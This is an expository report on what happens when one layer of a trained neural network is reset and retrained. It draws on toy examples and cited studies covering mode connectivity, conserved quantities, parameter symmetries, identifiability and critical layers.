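# Does a Reset Layer Relearn Its Original Function? Retraining, Mode Connectivity and Path Dependence in Large Neural Networks

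## The experiment and the ideas it rests on

A deep neural network is a mathematical function made of many simple stages called layers. Each layer has its own adjustable numbers, called weights. Training starts from random weights and changes them little by little until the network is good at a task such as labelling photographs or predicting the next word of a text.

In a reset experiment, a researcher trains a network, overwrites one layer's weights with random numbers, trains the network again and compares the new layer with the old one. The layer may return to its old weights, reach different weights that do the same job, or do something else while the network still regains its old score. Most published experiments have measured only the score, so their results don't show which of these outcomes occurred.

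### Layers, weights and gradient descent

A very small network is enough to show how this works. Its task is to output the absolute value of a number $x$, so both 1 and −1 should give 1. The first layer has three neurons. Each neuron multiplies $x$ by its weight and passes the result on if it is positive, or passes on zero if it is not (a clipping rule with the name ReLU). The second layer multiplies the three results by weights of its own and adds them up:

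$$f(x) = v_1\,\mathrm{ReLU}(w_1x) + v_2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(w_2x) + v_3\,\mathrm{ReLU}(w_3x)$$

With $w = (0.75, 0.25, -1)$ and every $v$ equal to 1, the network's output is exactly right. The first two neurons handle positive inputs and the third handles negative ones. Layers in large networks work the same way with thousands of neurons.

Training needs a measure of error, called the loss. For this network, we use the average squared error over the inputs 1 and −1. Gradient descent calculates how the loss would change if each weight rose slightly, moves all the weights a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats. Suppose the $v$ weights stay at 1 and the first layer starts at $(0.3, 0.2, -0.7)$. The outputs are 0.5 and 0.7 instead of 1, so the loss is 0.17. One step of size 0.1 moves the weights to $(0.35, 0.25, -0.73)$ and lowers the loss to about 0.12. After many steps,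 the weights settle at $(0.55, 0.45, -1)$, where the loss is zero. Large networks use stochastic gradient descent, which computes each step from a small random batch of examples.

The example also shows why initialisation, the choice of starting weights, has to be random. The first two neurons' weights change by the same amount at every step, so the gap of 0.1 between them stays the same. If the weights had started equal, they would have stayed equal, and one of the neurons would have been redundant. A seed is the number that fixes a run's random choices, such as the starting weights and the order of the data. Fittschen, Messner and colleagues (2026), in *What Survives the Reset*, trained each of their language models with three seeds. Changing the seed also changed the tokenizer, the scheme that cuts text into pieces.

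### Residual connections and the transformer block

In the small network, the second layer sees only what the first one passes on. Many modern networks have residual connections, which add a layer's output to its input and pass on the sum. The transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, has them throughout. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe it in terms of a residual stream, a running vector for each piece of text that every layer reads from and adds to. One transformer block makes two additions to the stream $r$ (leaving out a normalisation step):

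$$r' = r + \mathrm{Attention}(r), \qquad r'' = r' + \mathrm{MLP}(r')$$

The attention layer moves information between positions in the text, using attention heads that work in parallel. The MLP is a two-layer network much like the small one above and processes each position separately.

When a transformer layer is reset to random weights, later layers still receive the stream from earlier layers, with some random material added, whereas in a plain chain a random layer garbles everything that later layers receive. Tamkin, Singh and colleagues (2020), in *Investigating Transferability in Pretrained Language Models*, point out that a transformer can therefore learn to ignore a reset layer. It could then recover much of its performance even if that layer contributes nothing.

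The definition of "one layer" also varies. Martic, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Scaling Shared Model Governance via Model Splitting*, reset single layers in some image networks and whole residual blocks of several layers in others. Fittschen and colleagues re-drew the weights of a transformer's entire first block in some runs and of a few attention heads in others.

### The four steps and the choices they leave open

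Martic and colleagues describe the standard form of the experiment, which is to train a model, reinitialise part of it, train it again, and check whether the loss returns to its original level. If the trained weights of a network with $D$ layers are $(\theta_1, \dots, \theta_D)$, the reset replaces one layer's weights, $\theta_d$, with random values and leaves the rest unchanged, and the experimenter chooses the other details.

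Zhang, Bengio and Singer (2019), in *Are All Layers Created Equal?*, distinguish two ways of resetting a layer. "Re-initialization" restores the values the layer had before training, while "re-randomization" draws new values from the same distribution. They did not retrain after the reset, but the choice can matter a great deal when a network is retrained. Suppose the small network's first layer started at $(0.6, 0.1, -0.4)$ and training took it to $(0.75, 0.25, -1)$, with the second layer fixed at 1 throughout. If the first layer is reset to its starting values and retrained, it returns to exactly those trained weights. The fresh draw $(0.3, 0.2, -0.7)$ leads instead to $(0.55, 0.45, -1)$. A draw with three positive weights never recovers, because every neuron outputs zero for the input −1, so the gradient for that input vanishes and the loss gets stuck at 0.5. In a large network, restoring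 the starting values gives much less assurance that the layer will return to its trained weights, because the surrounding layers have usually changed since the first run began.

Martic and colleagues tried both frozen and joint retraining. In frozen retraining, only the reset layer's weights are updated, so it has to fit the layers around it as they are. In joint retraining, all the weights are updated, so the surrounding layers can also adapt to the reset layer. A restored score after joint retraining is therefore weaker evidence that the reset layer has relearned its original function.

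Experiments also differ in the data used for retraining. Tamkin and colleagues reset layers of Google's language model BERT and trained the whole model on new tasks, such as judging whether a review is positive. This measures how useful the lost weights were for the new task, on which the model had no original score to recover. Retraining on the original data can also be hard. For example, a game-playing agent generates its own training data by playing, and Martic and colleagues note that an agent with a reset layer has to explore to find useful experience again.

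Some experiments disrupt a layer without fully resetting it. *Anatomical Heterogeneity in Transformer Language Models* (2026) added noise to one layer, with half the standard deviation of that layer's weights. It then froze the other layers and counted the training steps until the model predicted text nearly as well as before. Much of the original layer survives the noise, so a quick recovery is weak evidence about relearning from scratch.

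### Performance, function and weights

Retraining might recover three different things. Performance recovery means the retrained network reaches the original loss or accuracy. Functional recovery means the retrained layer gives the same outputs as the original layer for the same inputs. Weight recovery means the layer has its original weights again, exactly or up to a symmetry.

The small network shows that performance can recover without the reset layer relearning its original function. After the first layer is redrawn at random and retrained, the loss returns to zero and the network gives the right answer for every $x$. But for the input 1, the original first layer produced $(0.75, 0.25, 0)$, while the retrained one produces $(0.55, 0.45, 0)$. The second layer only adds these numbers, so the final output is 1 in both cases and doesn't reveal the change.

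Retraining can also restore a layer's function without restoring its weights. In this case, the first layer stays at its original $(0.75, 0.25, -1)$ and the second layer, originally $(1, 1, 1)$, is reset. The first two neurons always fire in the ratio three to one, so any $v_1$ and $v_2$ with $0.75v_1 + 0.25v_2 = 1$ reproduce their original contribution to the output. If $v_1$ and $v_2$ restart at 0.6 and 0.2, frozen retraining ends at $(1.2, 0.4, 1)$. The retrained layer has different weights but matches the original on every input the first layer can produce.

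The qualifier "up to a symmetry" is needed because some weight changes make no difference to what any network of a given design computes. Ito, Yamada and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Really Need Permutations?*, describe the best-known case, in which reordering a layer's neurons and making the matching change in the next layer leaves the network's function unchanged. Doubling a ReLU neuron's incoming weights and halving its outgoing ones also preserves the function. Elhage and colleagues observe that one can likewise rotate a transformer's whole residual stream if one rotates every matrix that touches it. Comparing weights entry by entry would therefore show large differences between networks that compute the same function. Comparing layer outputs requires similar care, since reordering the neurons reorders their outputs too. The step from $(1, 1, 1)$ to $(1.2, 0.4, 1)$ is not a symmetry in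 this sense, because it works only with the particular weights in the first layer.

Networks can also score equally well while computing different functions outside toy settings. Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang (2020), in *What is being transferred in transfer learning?*, trained image networks from random starting weights and found that pairs with high accuracy made different mistakes and had very dissimilar internal features. Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, compared copies of BERT that differed only in their seed. The copies scored about equally well on ordinary test data when deciding whether one sentence follows from another. On trick sentences they split into groups, with some relying on syntax and others on shared words. A model that relies on shared words would wrongly label "The dog was scared by the cat" as following from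 "The dog scared the cat".

Neither team reset a layer, and a single layer among trained neighbours has less freedom to learn a different solution than a whole network does. By contrast, *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025) reports that a mechanism did recover. Researchers retrained a corrupted language model on its original data for a narrow number-comparison task, then examined individual attention heads and MLPs and found that the original mechanism had returned. They did not reset a layer either, but a claim of functional recovery needs this kind of check on individual components.

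### Loss landscape, barriers and basins

The loss landscape is the loss as a function of all the network's weights. The small network has six weights, so its landscape is a surface over six dimensions, and training moves downhill on it. The original and retrained networks are two points on this surface, and one way to compare them is to measure the loss at points between them.

The loss barrier does this along a straight line. For two sets of weights $\theta_a$ and $\theta_b$ with loss $L$, Ito and colleagues give the usual definition:

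$$B(\theta_a,\theta_b)=\max_{0\le\lambda\le1}\Big(L\big(\lambda\theta_a+(1-\lambda)\theta_b\big)-\big(\lambda L(\theta_a)+(1-\lambda)L(\theta_b)\big)\Big)$$

Here $\lambda$ is the position on the line, and the subtracted term is the weighted average of the losses at the two ends. The networks are linearly mode connected if the barrier is close to zero, but researchers need a cut-off for "close". *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues, 2019) measured classification error at 30 points along the line and counted a rise of less than 2% above the average of the two ends as no barrier.

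The original small network has first-layer weights $(0.75, 0.25, -1)$, and exchanging its first and third neurons gives $(-1, 0.25, 0.75)$. The second layer's weights are all 1, so both networks output exactly $|x|$ and have zero loss. Halfway between them, the weights are $(-0.125, 0.25, -0.125)$. That network outputs 0.25 for both inputs, so its loss is $0.75^2 = 0.5625$. The loss is no higher anywhere else on the line between the two networks, so the barrier is 0.5625. Barriers are typically highest at the halfway point, according to *Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation* (2024). The version retrained from a fresh draw has weights $(0.55, 0.45, -1)$. Every blend of this version and the original still outputs $|x|$, so the barrier between them is zero.

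So the barrier is high between two networks that compute the same thing, and absent between two whose first layers compute different things. The barrier describes the loss landscape, so measuring it cannot replace a test of function. Rescaling makes the mismatch worse. *Understanding Mode Connectivity via Parameter Space Symmetry* (2025) proves that, with activations such as ReLU, the barrier between two equally good solutions can be arbitrarily large.

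A basin is a region of low loss in which a straight line between any two networks crosses no barrier. Neyshabur and colleagues complain that people use the word loosely. They insist on straight lines because curved low-loss paths seem to exist between almost any two trained networks, so a definition that allowed curves would put nearly all networks in one basin. The word has a second sense in recent work on large language models. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, use it for a region around one model where random changes to the weights barely affect performance.

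### Why people ask

Martic and colleagues, most of them at DeepMind, had a practical aim, which was to let two parties own a model jointly so that neither could use it without the other's consent. One party, Alice, would hold the first layer and the other, Bob, would hold the rest, and they would exchange only intermediate results. This is safe only if Bob cannot easily recreate Alice's layer. They measured how much training it took to complete a model, as a fraction of the original training, and found that full recovery took about 0.4 in many settings. Bob could use a recreated layer that performed well even if it computed something different from Alice's, which helps explain why their experiments track only performance. Hardware failure raises a similar problem. *All is Not Lost* (2025) simulated the loss of whole stages of a language model during training and compared ways to refill them,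 including random weights and averages of the neighbouring stages.

The other reason is path dependence, the sensitivity of the final model to the details and history of its training. If path dependence is low, data and architecture almost entirely determine what a model computes, but if it is high, the random seed or the order of the data can also determine part of it.

Alignment researchers debate how strong path dependence is, since it affects whether the result of a check made early in training still holds at the end. The answer can depend on which property one examines. Fittschen and colleagues studied induction heads, attention heads that continue a pattern when it repeats. They did three training runs from the same random transformer body, with different seeds for the rest. All three runs developed induction heads, but no position had one in every run. When the body had already been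 trained on English, the heads appeared in nearly the same places every time.

Resetting a layer erases only that layer's history. If retraining from many new random initializations always led back to the same function, the layer's starting point would hardly matter. That would not show that the data and architecture alone determine the function, though, because the remaining layers were shaped by the first training run.

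## What the other layers determine about a reset layer

The layers that survive a reset still hold the results of the first training run, and they limit what the reset layer can become. To see how tightly, write the network as three functions applied in turn:

$$f(x) = g\big(h_W(e(x))\big)$$

Here $e$ stands for all the earlier layers, $h_W$ for the reset layer with weights $W$, and $g$ for all the later layers. Frozen retraining leaves $e$ and $g$ alone. Each training example $x_i$ therefore always reaches the reset layer as the same vector, its activation $a_i = e(x_i)$, and the loss depends only on $W$:

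$$L(W) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ell\big(g(h_W(a_i)),\, y_i\big)$$

where $y_i$ is the right answer for example $i$ and $\ell$ is the error on one example. The original weights normally sit at or near a minimum of $L$, since the first run ended there. Retraining returns to them if $L$ has no other minimum, or if the random start happens to lead to the right one. Under joint retraining $e$ and $g$ move as well, so $L$ changes shape while the reset layer is descending it.

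### A network with two weights

In *Layer-wise Linear Mode Connectivity*, Adilova, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2023) study nearly the smallest network in which two layers interact. The first layer multiplies its input by $w_1$, the second multiplies the result by $w_2$, and the loss is $(1 - w_1w_2)^2$. This loss trains the network to return an input of 1 unchanged, which it does exactly whenever the product of the two weights is 1.

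Suppose training ends at $(2, 0.5)$ and a reset then changes $w_2$ to −1. The loss jumps from 0 to 9. If $w_1$ stays frozen at 2, the loss is $(1-2w_2)^2$, a parabola whose only minimum is at $w_2 = 0.5$. Gradient descent returns $w_2$ to 0.5 from −1 or any other starting value, so performance, function and weight all recover.

Joint retraining ends somewhere else. Gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, moves the two weights as follows:

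$$\frac{dw_1}{dt} = 2(1-w_1w_2)\,w_2, \qquad \frac{dw_2}{dt} = 2(1-w_1w_2)\,w_1$$

Multiplying the first equation by $w_1$ and the second by $w_2$ makes their right-hand sides identical, so $w_1^2 - w_2^2$ stays constant during training. This quantity was $4 - 0.25 = 3.75$ at the original solution. The reset changes it to $4 - 1 = 3$, and joint training can't return it to 3.75. Since $w_1^2$ can't fall below 3, $w_1$ stays positive, and the only solution training can reach is about $(1.82, 0.55)$.

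The network as a whole computes its old function again, but the reset layer doesn't. It multiplies by 0.55 instead of 0.5, which reproduces the network's old function only with the new first layer. With the old $w_1 = 2$, it would output 1.10.

The outcome also depends on the value drawn for the reset weight. After a reset to −0.5, training returns exactly to $(2, 0.5)$, because squaring removes the sign. After a reset to −3, it ends near $(-0.44, -2.28)$, with both signs flipped. A reset to exactly −2 sends both weights to zero, where the gradient vanishes and the loss stays at 1.

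Larger networks have conserved quantities of the same kind, which Marcotte, Gribonval and Peyré (2025) identify in *Transformative or Conservative?*. For each hidden ReLU neuron in a two-layer block, gradient flow conserves the squared length of its outgoing weights minus the squared length of its incoming ones. In an attention head, the query and key matrices, $Q$ and $K$, determine which positions the head attends to, and the value and output matrices, $V$ and $O$, determine what it copies from them. Gradient flow conserves $QQ^\top - KK^\top$ and $VV^\top - OO^\top$. Marcotte and colleagues also prove that a block inside a deep residual network has exactly the same conserved quantities as it would on its own, at least for designs without normalisation layers.

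The kind of reset therefore matters. Restoring a whole block to its initial weights also restores its conserved quantities, since these were the same at the start and end of the first run. Drawing new random weights nearly always changes these quantities, and under gradient flow the block can then never return to its exact trained weights.

Practical training follows these laws less strictly. With stochastic gradient descent, the conserved quantities drift at each step by an amount that grows with the square of the step size. Adam, the optimiser that most language-model developers use, departs further from the laws. For a simplified Adam on two-layer linear networks, Marcotte and colleagues found by computation that nothing is conserved, except when each layer has a single weight, where $|w_1| - |w_2|$ stays constant. Joint retraining after the reset to −1 then reaches about $(1.62, 0.62)$,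 so the choice of optimiser alone can determine which solution it reaches.

### Convex losses and their many minimisers

The parabola in $w_2$ is a simple example of a convex function. Between any two points, a convex loss never rises above the straight line joining its values at those points. It has no local minima higher than its lowest possible value, so gradient descent with small enough steps brings the loss down to that value from any starting point.

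If the reset layer is the final linear layer and everything before it stays frozen, the loss is convex in the layer's weights $W$, however complicated the earlier layers are. The prediction $Wa_i$ is linear in $W$, and the usual losses (squared error and cross-entropy) are convex functions of the prediction.

Adilova and colleagues prove a similar result for any single layer of a deep linear network, meaning one with no ReLU or other nonlinearity between its layers. The proof is short. The network's output is a product of matrices. Replace the $k$-th matrix by the blend $\alpha W^{(k)} + (1-\alpha)W'^{(k)}$ and hold all the others fixed. The prediction error then has the form $C + \alpha D$, where $C$ and $D$ don't depend on $\alpha$, so

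$$L(\alpha) = \lVert C + \alpha D\rVert^2, \qquad L''(\alpha) = 2\lVert D\rVert^2 \ge 0$$

The loss is convex along the line because its second derivative is never negative. This argument works only for one layer at a time. In the two-weight network, $(2, 0.5)$ and $(0.5, 2)$ both have zero loss, but their midpoint $(1.25, 1.25)$ has a loss of about 0.32.

The theorem doesn't extend to nonlinear networks in general. The small ReLU network of the previous section is a counterexample, since a first layer with three positive weights got stuck at a loss of 0.5. Still, the layer-wise connectivity that the same team measured in nonlinear networks often looks as it would if the theorem held.

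Even a convex loss can have many minimisers. A trough, for example, is convex and has a whole line of lowest points. In the proof above, the minimum is flat wherever $D = 0$, meaning that two different settings of the layer give the same predictions on all the training examples. Frozen retraining then always restores the loss, but the random starting point determines which minimiser it reaches.

### Directions that receive no gradient

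The flat directions have a concrete description. Let the reset layer be a matrix $W$ and let the next layer be a frozen matrix $B$, so that the prediction is $BWa_i$. With squared error, the gradient is

$$\nabla L(W) = \frac{2}{N}\sum_i B^\top\big(BWa_i - y_i\big)\,a_i^\top$$

Take an input direction $u$ that the data never excite, meaning $a_i^\top u = 0$ for every example. Multiplying the gradient by $u$ on the right gives zero, so no training step ever changes $Wu$. Now take an output direction $v$ that the next layer never reads, meaning $Bv = 0$. Multiplying by $v^\top$ on the left gives zero too, so $v^\top W$ never changes either. If $P$ is the projection onto the directions that the activations span, and $R$ the projection onto the directions that $B$ reads, then frozen retraining ends at

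$$W_{\text{final}} = W_{\text{reset}} + R\,(W_{\text{orig}} - W_{\text{reset}})\,P$$

provided the original weights had reached the lowest loss. The part of the layer that is both excited and read returns exactly, and everything else keeps the random values from the reset.

A two-by-two case makes this visible. Suppose every activation has the form $(x, 0)$ and the next layer reads only the first coordinate of the output. The original, reset and retrained matrices are

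$$\begin{pmatrix}2 & 0\\ 0 & 0\end{pmatrix} \;\to\; \begin{pmatrix}0.3 & -0.5\\ 0.8 & 0.1\end{pmatrix} \;\to\; \begin{pmatrix}2 & -0.5\\ 0.8 & 0.1\end{pmatrix}$$

Only the top-left entry receives a gradient, because the right-hand column multiplies a coordinate that is always zero in training and the bottom row writes to a coordinate that nothing reads. On the training data, the coordinate that the next layer reads is $2x$, as it was before the reset, so the network's predictions are the same and its performance has fully recovered. The unread coordinate is $0.8x$ where it used to be 0, which has no effect as long as the later layers don't change. But if a new kind of input produces the activation $(0, 1)$, the next layer receives −0.5 where it used to receive 0, so the layer has not recovered its original function on unfamiliar inputs.

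Part of this also holds for nonlinear networks. Whatever layers follow a weight matrix, its gradient is a sum of terms $\delta_i a_i^\top$, where $a_i$ is the matrix's input on example $i$ and $\delta_i$ is the derivative of the loss with respect to its output. So the matrix stays untrained along any input direction in which the data have no component. Output directions that don't affect later layers are probably rarer in a transformer, because every later layer takes the residual stream as input and normalisation steps depend on the length of the whole vector.

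Advani and Saxe (2017), in *High-dimensional dynamics of generalization error in neural networks*, analysed a one-layer linear network that learns from examples produced by another linear network. With fewer examples than weights, some directions have zero variance in the data. The paper calls these unexcited directions a "frozen subspace", and the starting weights there affect the network's outputs on new inputs "even after arbitrarily long training". Advani and Saxe extended the argument to a network with a fixed random hidden layer, in which only the output weights train, a setup very close to frozen retraining of a final layer. If the hidden layer has more neurons than there are training examples, the output weights never change along the surplus directions.

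Their solution also covers directions in which the data vary only slightly. In a direction with variance $\lambda$ (up to a scale factor), the starting error shrinks like $e^{-\lambda t/\tau}$, where $\tau$ sets the speed of learning. At $t = 5\tau$, a direction with $\lambda = 1$ has lost over 99% of its starting error, and one with $\lambda = 0.01$ has lost about 5%. A layer in a large language model processes far more activations than it has input coordinates, so directions with exactly zero variance should be uncommon there. Low-variance directions are more likely to be a problem, because retraining usually stops once the loss looks good, long before the weights in those directions have converged.

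*Signal-to-Noise Ratio and Sample Size Govern Representational Alignment in Neural Networks*, a 2026 paper, points out that small starting values in the silent directions add little to the output. A reset that draws small random weights therefore leaves a smaller residue than one that draws large weights.

*Discovering Symmetries in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and colleagues, 2026) treats parameter changes that preserve a network's outputs on particular data as data-dependent symmetries. It gives conditions under which a symmetry of a small subnetwork extends to the full model, and reports symmetries that an automated search found in pretrained transformers. These changes are not full symmetries in this report's sense, because they can alter the function on other inputs.

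### What weight decay changes

Most large-scale training adds weight decay, which pulls every weight towards zero at a rate proportional to its size:

$$\frac{dW}{dt} = -\nabla L(W) - \lambda W$$

In a silent direction the first term is zero, so only the pull toward zero remains and the random values fade as $e^{-\lambda t}$, where $\lambda$ is the strength of the decay. In the two-by-two example, −0.5, 0.8 and 0.1 all go to zero. The top-left entry settles slightly below 2, at about 1.99 if $\lambda = 0.01$ and $x^2$ averages 1. Every random draw now leads to the same matrix because the loss with decay has a single minimum.

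That matrix nearly equals the original only because the original had zeros in the silent directions. If the first run used no weight decay, the original layer may still hold random values from its initialization there. Decay during retraining will erase the reset layer's new random values but won't restore the original ones. The retrained weights can closely match the originals only if both runs use the same decay and train long enough for it to take effect.

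*Minnorm training* (2018) tested a related method, which looks for the smallest weights that fit the data. Under plain gradient descent, the test error of a linear network depended on the scale of its starting weights. The norm-minimising method removed that dependence and eventually matched a network from which the experimenters had deleted the silent weights by hand.

Weight decay also shrinks the conserved quantities towards zero. In the two-weight network, that quantity is $w_1^2 - w_2^2$, so joint retraining after the reset to −1 drifts to a point near $(1, 1)$. The original solution $(2, 0.5)$ would drift there too if its training continued with decay. After the reset to −3, though, the weights end near $(-1, -1)$, which has the same size and computes the same function. Weight decay doesn't favour one solution over another when they differ only by a symmetry of this kind, and nonlinear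 blocks have many such solutions.

### Symmetries inside a block

Up to here the reset layer has been a single matrix. If a reset covers a whole MLP block, which computes $W_{\text{out}}\,\mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{in}}r)$ from its input $r$, there is an interior that no other layer touches. Take a block with two hidden neurons and these weights:

$$W_{\text{in}} = \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}, \qquad W_{\text{out}} = \begin{pmatrix}2&0\\0&3\end{pmatrix}$$

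Swapping the two neurons means swapping the rows of $W_{\text{in}}$ and the columns of $W_{\text{out}}$. This moves all the non-zero entries, but the block still outputs $(2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(r_1),\, 3\,\mathrm{ReLU}(r_2))$. A block with 96 hidden neurons has about $10^{150}$ equivalent orderings, and the ReLU rescaling described earlier gives each one a continuous range of equivalent versions. Zhao (2025), in *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*, attributes a significant part of the redundancy in neural network weights to symmetries.

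The swap happens between the block's input and its output, so frozen neighbours don't restrict any of this, but they do fix the coordinates at both ends. The earlier layers still supply $r_1$ and $r_2$ in the same places, and the later layers still read the results from the same places. A retrained block that computed the right numbers but output them in the wrong order would give wrong predictions. Joint retraining removes this restriction, because the later layers can learn the new order.

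Whether the neurons can swap roles therefore depends on how much of the block the experimenter resets. If the experimenter randomizes only $W_{\text{in}}$ and keeps $W_{\text{out}}$ frozen at the values above, the first neuron has to produce the first output and the second neuron the second, so they can't swap. The small network in the previous section had more freedom only because its second-layer weights were all equal.

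Attention layers have similar freedoms. The layer adds up the outputs of its heads, so their order makes no difference, and eight heads have 40,320 orderings. Inside a head, the score between positions $m$ and $n$ depends on the query and key matrices only through their product:

$$\text{score}_{mn} = x_m W_Q W_K^\top x_n^\top$$

Doubling every query weight and halving every key weight leaves the attention score the same. More generally, so does applying any invertible change of basis to the queries and the compensating change to the keys. The value and output matrices can be changed in the same way without changing the layer's output.

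Many current models use rotary position encodings, which encode how far apart two positions are by rotating a head's queries and keys. This puts a rotation $R_{m-n}$ between $W_Q$ and $W_K^\top$, so most changes of basis no longer cancel. *Functional Equivalence in Attention* (Tran, Bui and colleagues, 2026) proves that the changes that still cancel rotate and rescale pairs of coordinates separately. For a head of dimension 128, this cuts the freedom in the queries and keys from 16,384 continuous parameters to 128. Rotary encodings don't affect the freedom in the values and outputs.

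Tran and colleagues also reset the first attention layer of several transformers and retrained it with everything else frozen. To compare the retrained layers, they had to match the heads and then align the bases inside them, because differences in head order or basis can create loss barriers between layers that compute the same thing.

Some properties of a block don't depend on its interior coordinates and can be informative. One is the product $W_{\text{out}}W_{\text{in}}$, which stays the same when the hidden neurons are reordered or rescaled. Park (2026), in *I Dropped a Neural Net*, used it to solve a puzzle from the trading firm Jane Street, which had taken apart a residual network of 48 blocks and shuffled the matrices. For matrices from the same block, the product had a strong negative diagonal. A score measuring this diagonal was at least 1.76 for all 48 true pairs and at most 0.58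 for all 2,256 false ones. Park then recovered the order of the blocks by swapping neighbouring blocks until the network reproduced its original predictions exactly.

A network that Park trained from scratch on the same data also had negative diagonals, so this feature doesn't depend on one particular run. Park explains it by stability. A block outputs $x + r(x)$, and to leave the size of signals unchanged on average, the slope $j$ of $r$ has to satisfy (in one dimension) $\mathbb{E}[(1+j)^2] = 1$. That gives $\mathbb{E}[j] = -\tfrac12\mathbb{E}[j^2]$, which is negative. A reset block might well regain negative diagonals without regaining its specific function.

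The puzzle also shows a way for functions to move between layers. Each block adds only a small correction to its input, so exchanging two blocks changes the output very little. Under joint retraining, a reset block could plausibly learn part of a neighbour's function while the neighbour learns part of the reset block's original function. Frozen retraining prevents this because the neighbours can't change.

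### What identifiability theorems guarantee

Identifiability theorems go in the other direction, from function to weights. A network's weights are identifiable if any other weights that compute the same function differ from them only by the standard symmetries. Where this holds, a retrained network that computes the original function on all inputs must have the original weights, up to those symmetries.

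Freezing the neighbouring layers strengthens the conclusion. In a plain ReLU network, reordering or rescaling the neurons of a reset layer preserves the network's function only if the next weight matrix changes to match, and that matrix is frozen. So if the original weights are identifiable and no two neurons have outgoing weights that are positive multiples of each other, retraining can restore the network's function only by restoring the layer's original weights exactly.

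The proofs cover some designs much better than others. Shahverdi, Marchetti and colleagues (2026), in *Identifiable Equivariant Networks are Layerwise Equivariant*, review them:

| Network | What the proofs establish |
|---|---|
| Tanh activations | Weights determined up to neuron order and sign flips |
| A broad family of sigmoid-like activations | Determined up to neuron order |
| Linear, hidden layers of equal width | Determined up to any invertible change of basis between layers |
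| Deep ReLU | Partial results |
| Deep softmax attention | Open |

All these results need an exception for degenerate weights. For instance, if a neuron's outgoing weights are all zero, its incoming weights can take any value without changing the network's output. Shahverdi and colleagues leave residual connections out of their theory and note that they make networks less identifiable, because a block with zero weights has no effect, which makes the network effectively shallower. The proofs therefore don't cover modern language models, which combine deep softmax attention with residual connections.

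ReLU networks are difficult partly because of the identity $\mathrm{ReLU}(x) - \mathrm{ReLU}(-x) = x$, which means that two neurons with opposite incoming weights can pass a signal through unchanged. Two such pairs can pass on a two-dimensional signal, and any invertible change of basis within that signal preserves the function. This allows far more freedom than reordering and rescaling neurons. Such pairs do appear in trained networks. Shahverdi and colleagues trained a small network to reproduce its input images, using GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU that satisfies the same identity. Many of the network's 64 first-layer filters had a negated copy.

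*Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters* (Grillo and Montúfar, 2026) proves the most general identifiability result for ReLU networks so far. For every architecture whose input and hidden layers are at least two neurons wide, there is an open set of identifiable weights, which therefore has positive volume. The "most" in the title refers to architectures. The theorem doesn't show that most weights are identifiable, or that training finds weights that are. The paper also constructs another open set, in which no neuron is superfluous but a continuous family of different weights still computes the same function.

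The results are stronger for a single attention layer. *Equivariant Neural Functional Networks for Transformers* (2024) characterised all the symmetries of standard multi-head attention, and Tran and colleagues did the same for attention with rotary encodings. If two such layers give the same output for every input sequence, their weights match up to head order and the permitted changes of basis. The theorems assume that each head's matrices have full rank and that no two heads compute their scores in the same way. Randomly drawn weights meet these conditions with probability 1, but trained heads can come close to violating them, for example when two heads have learned to compute nearly the same scores.

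When an experimenter resets one attention layer and freezes the rest, this single-layer theorem is the relevant one, so the open problem of deep attention doesn't matter here. Agreement on every input is a harder condition to meet, because retraining only pushes the layer to agree with the original on activations that the training data produce, and only as far as the later layers respond to the difference. In the two-by-two example, both matrices fit the data perfectly but disagreed on $(0, 1)$.

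Fiedler, Fornasier and colleagues (2021), in *Stable Recovery of Entangled Weights*, found the same gap in nonlinear networks. They trained one network to imitate another on a finite set of samples. The average error was small, but the two networks differed significantly on some inputs. Their method recovers the weights without ordinary training, by querying the original network at chosen inputs and estimating second derivatives of its output, which expose combinations of the weights. It needs on the order of $D^2 \times m$ queries, for $D$ input coordinates and $m$ neurons, and it works for smooth activations and layers that narrow towards the output. So a finite number of well-chosen inputs can determine some networks almost completely, but an ordinary training set may not contain such inputs.

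## What resetting one layer does before any retraining

If resetting a layer barely raises the loss, retraining can restore the network's old score while hardly changing that layer. A recovered score is therefore hard to interpret without the score just after the reset. The immediate damage ranges from almost nothing to total failure, often within one network.

### Critical and robust layers

In the founding study, Zhang and colleagues introduced the two kinds of reset, which return a layer to its own starting values or give it newly drawn random values. They trained image classifiers, reset one layer or residual block at a time, and measured the test error without further training. They called a layer "critical" if resetting it ruined the classifier's performance. They called the other layers "ambient" in a 2019 version of the paper and "robust" in the 2022 journal version. They set no numerical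 cut-off because the difference between the two groups was clear without one.

Their simplest network had three hidden layers of 256 neurons and a final classifying layer, and was trained to recognize handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. Replacing the trained weights in any one layer with new random values reduced accuracy to chance, about 10% for ten digits. When they instead restored the weights a layer had before training, accuracy fell substantially only for the first layer.

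Zhang and colleagues suggest that the upper layers of such a network act largely as random projections, which mix their inputs arbitrarily but keep much of the information. If so, the neighbouring layers have learned to work with one particular mixture. Resetting a layer to its starting values restores something close to that mixture, so the layer is robust to this reset and already performs most of its original function. A fresh random draw produces a mixture that the neighbouring layers can't use, so the same layer is critical under this reset and has to relearn its function from chance level.

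The journal version reports that robust layers are often the ones that training hardly moved, but the distance a layer moved does not reliably predict its robustness. In the MNIST network the two had no obvious relation, while in VGG16, a deeper network without residual connections, the robust upper layers had moved less on average.

Upper layers were more robust in wider fully connected networks, and less robust when the task changed from digits to the harder CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The critical layers were near the input in the VGG networks but spread throughout the ResNets, which have residual connections. The ResNet results below are for blocks returned to their own starting values.

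| Network | Data | Test error before reset | Mean error with one block reset |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | CIFAR-10 | 8.40% | 9.77% |
| ResNet-101 | CIFAR-10 | 8.53% | 8.87% |
| ResNet-152 | CIFAR-10 | 8.54% | 8.74% |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 34.74% | 38.54% |
| ResNet-101 | ImageNet | 32.78% | 33.84% |
| ResNet-152 | ImageNet | 31.74% | 32.42% |

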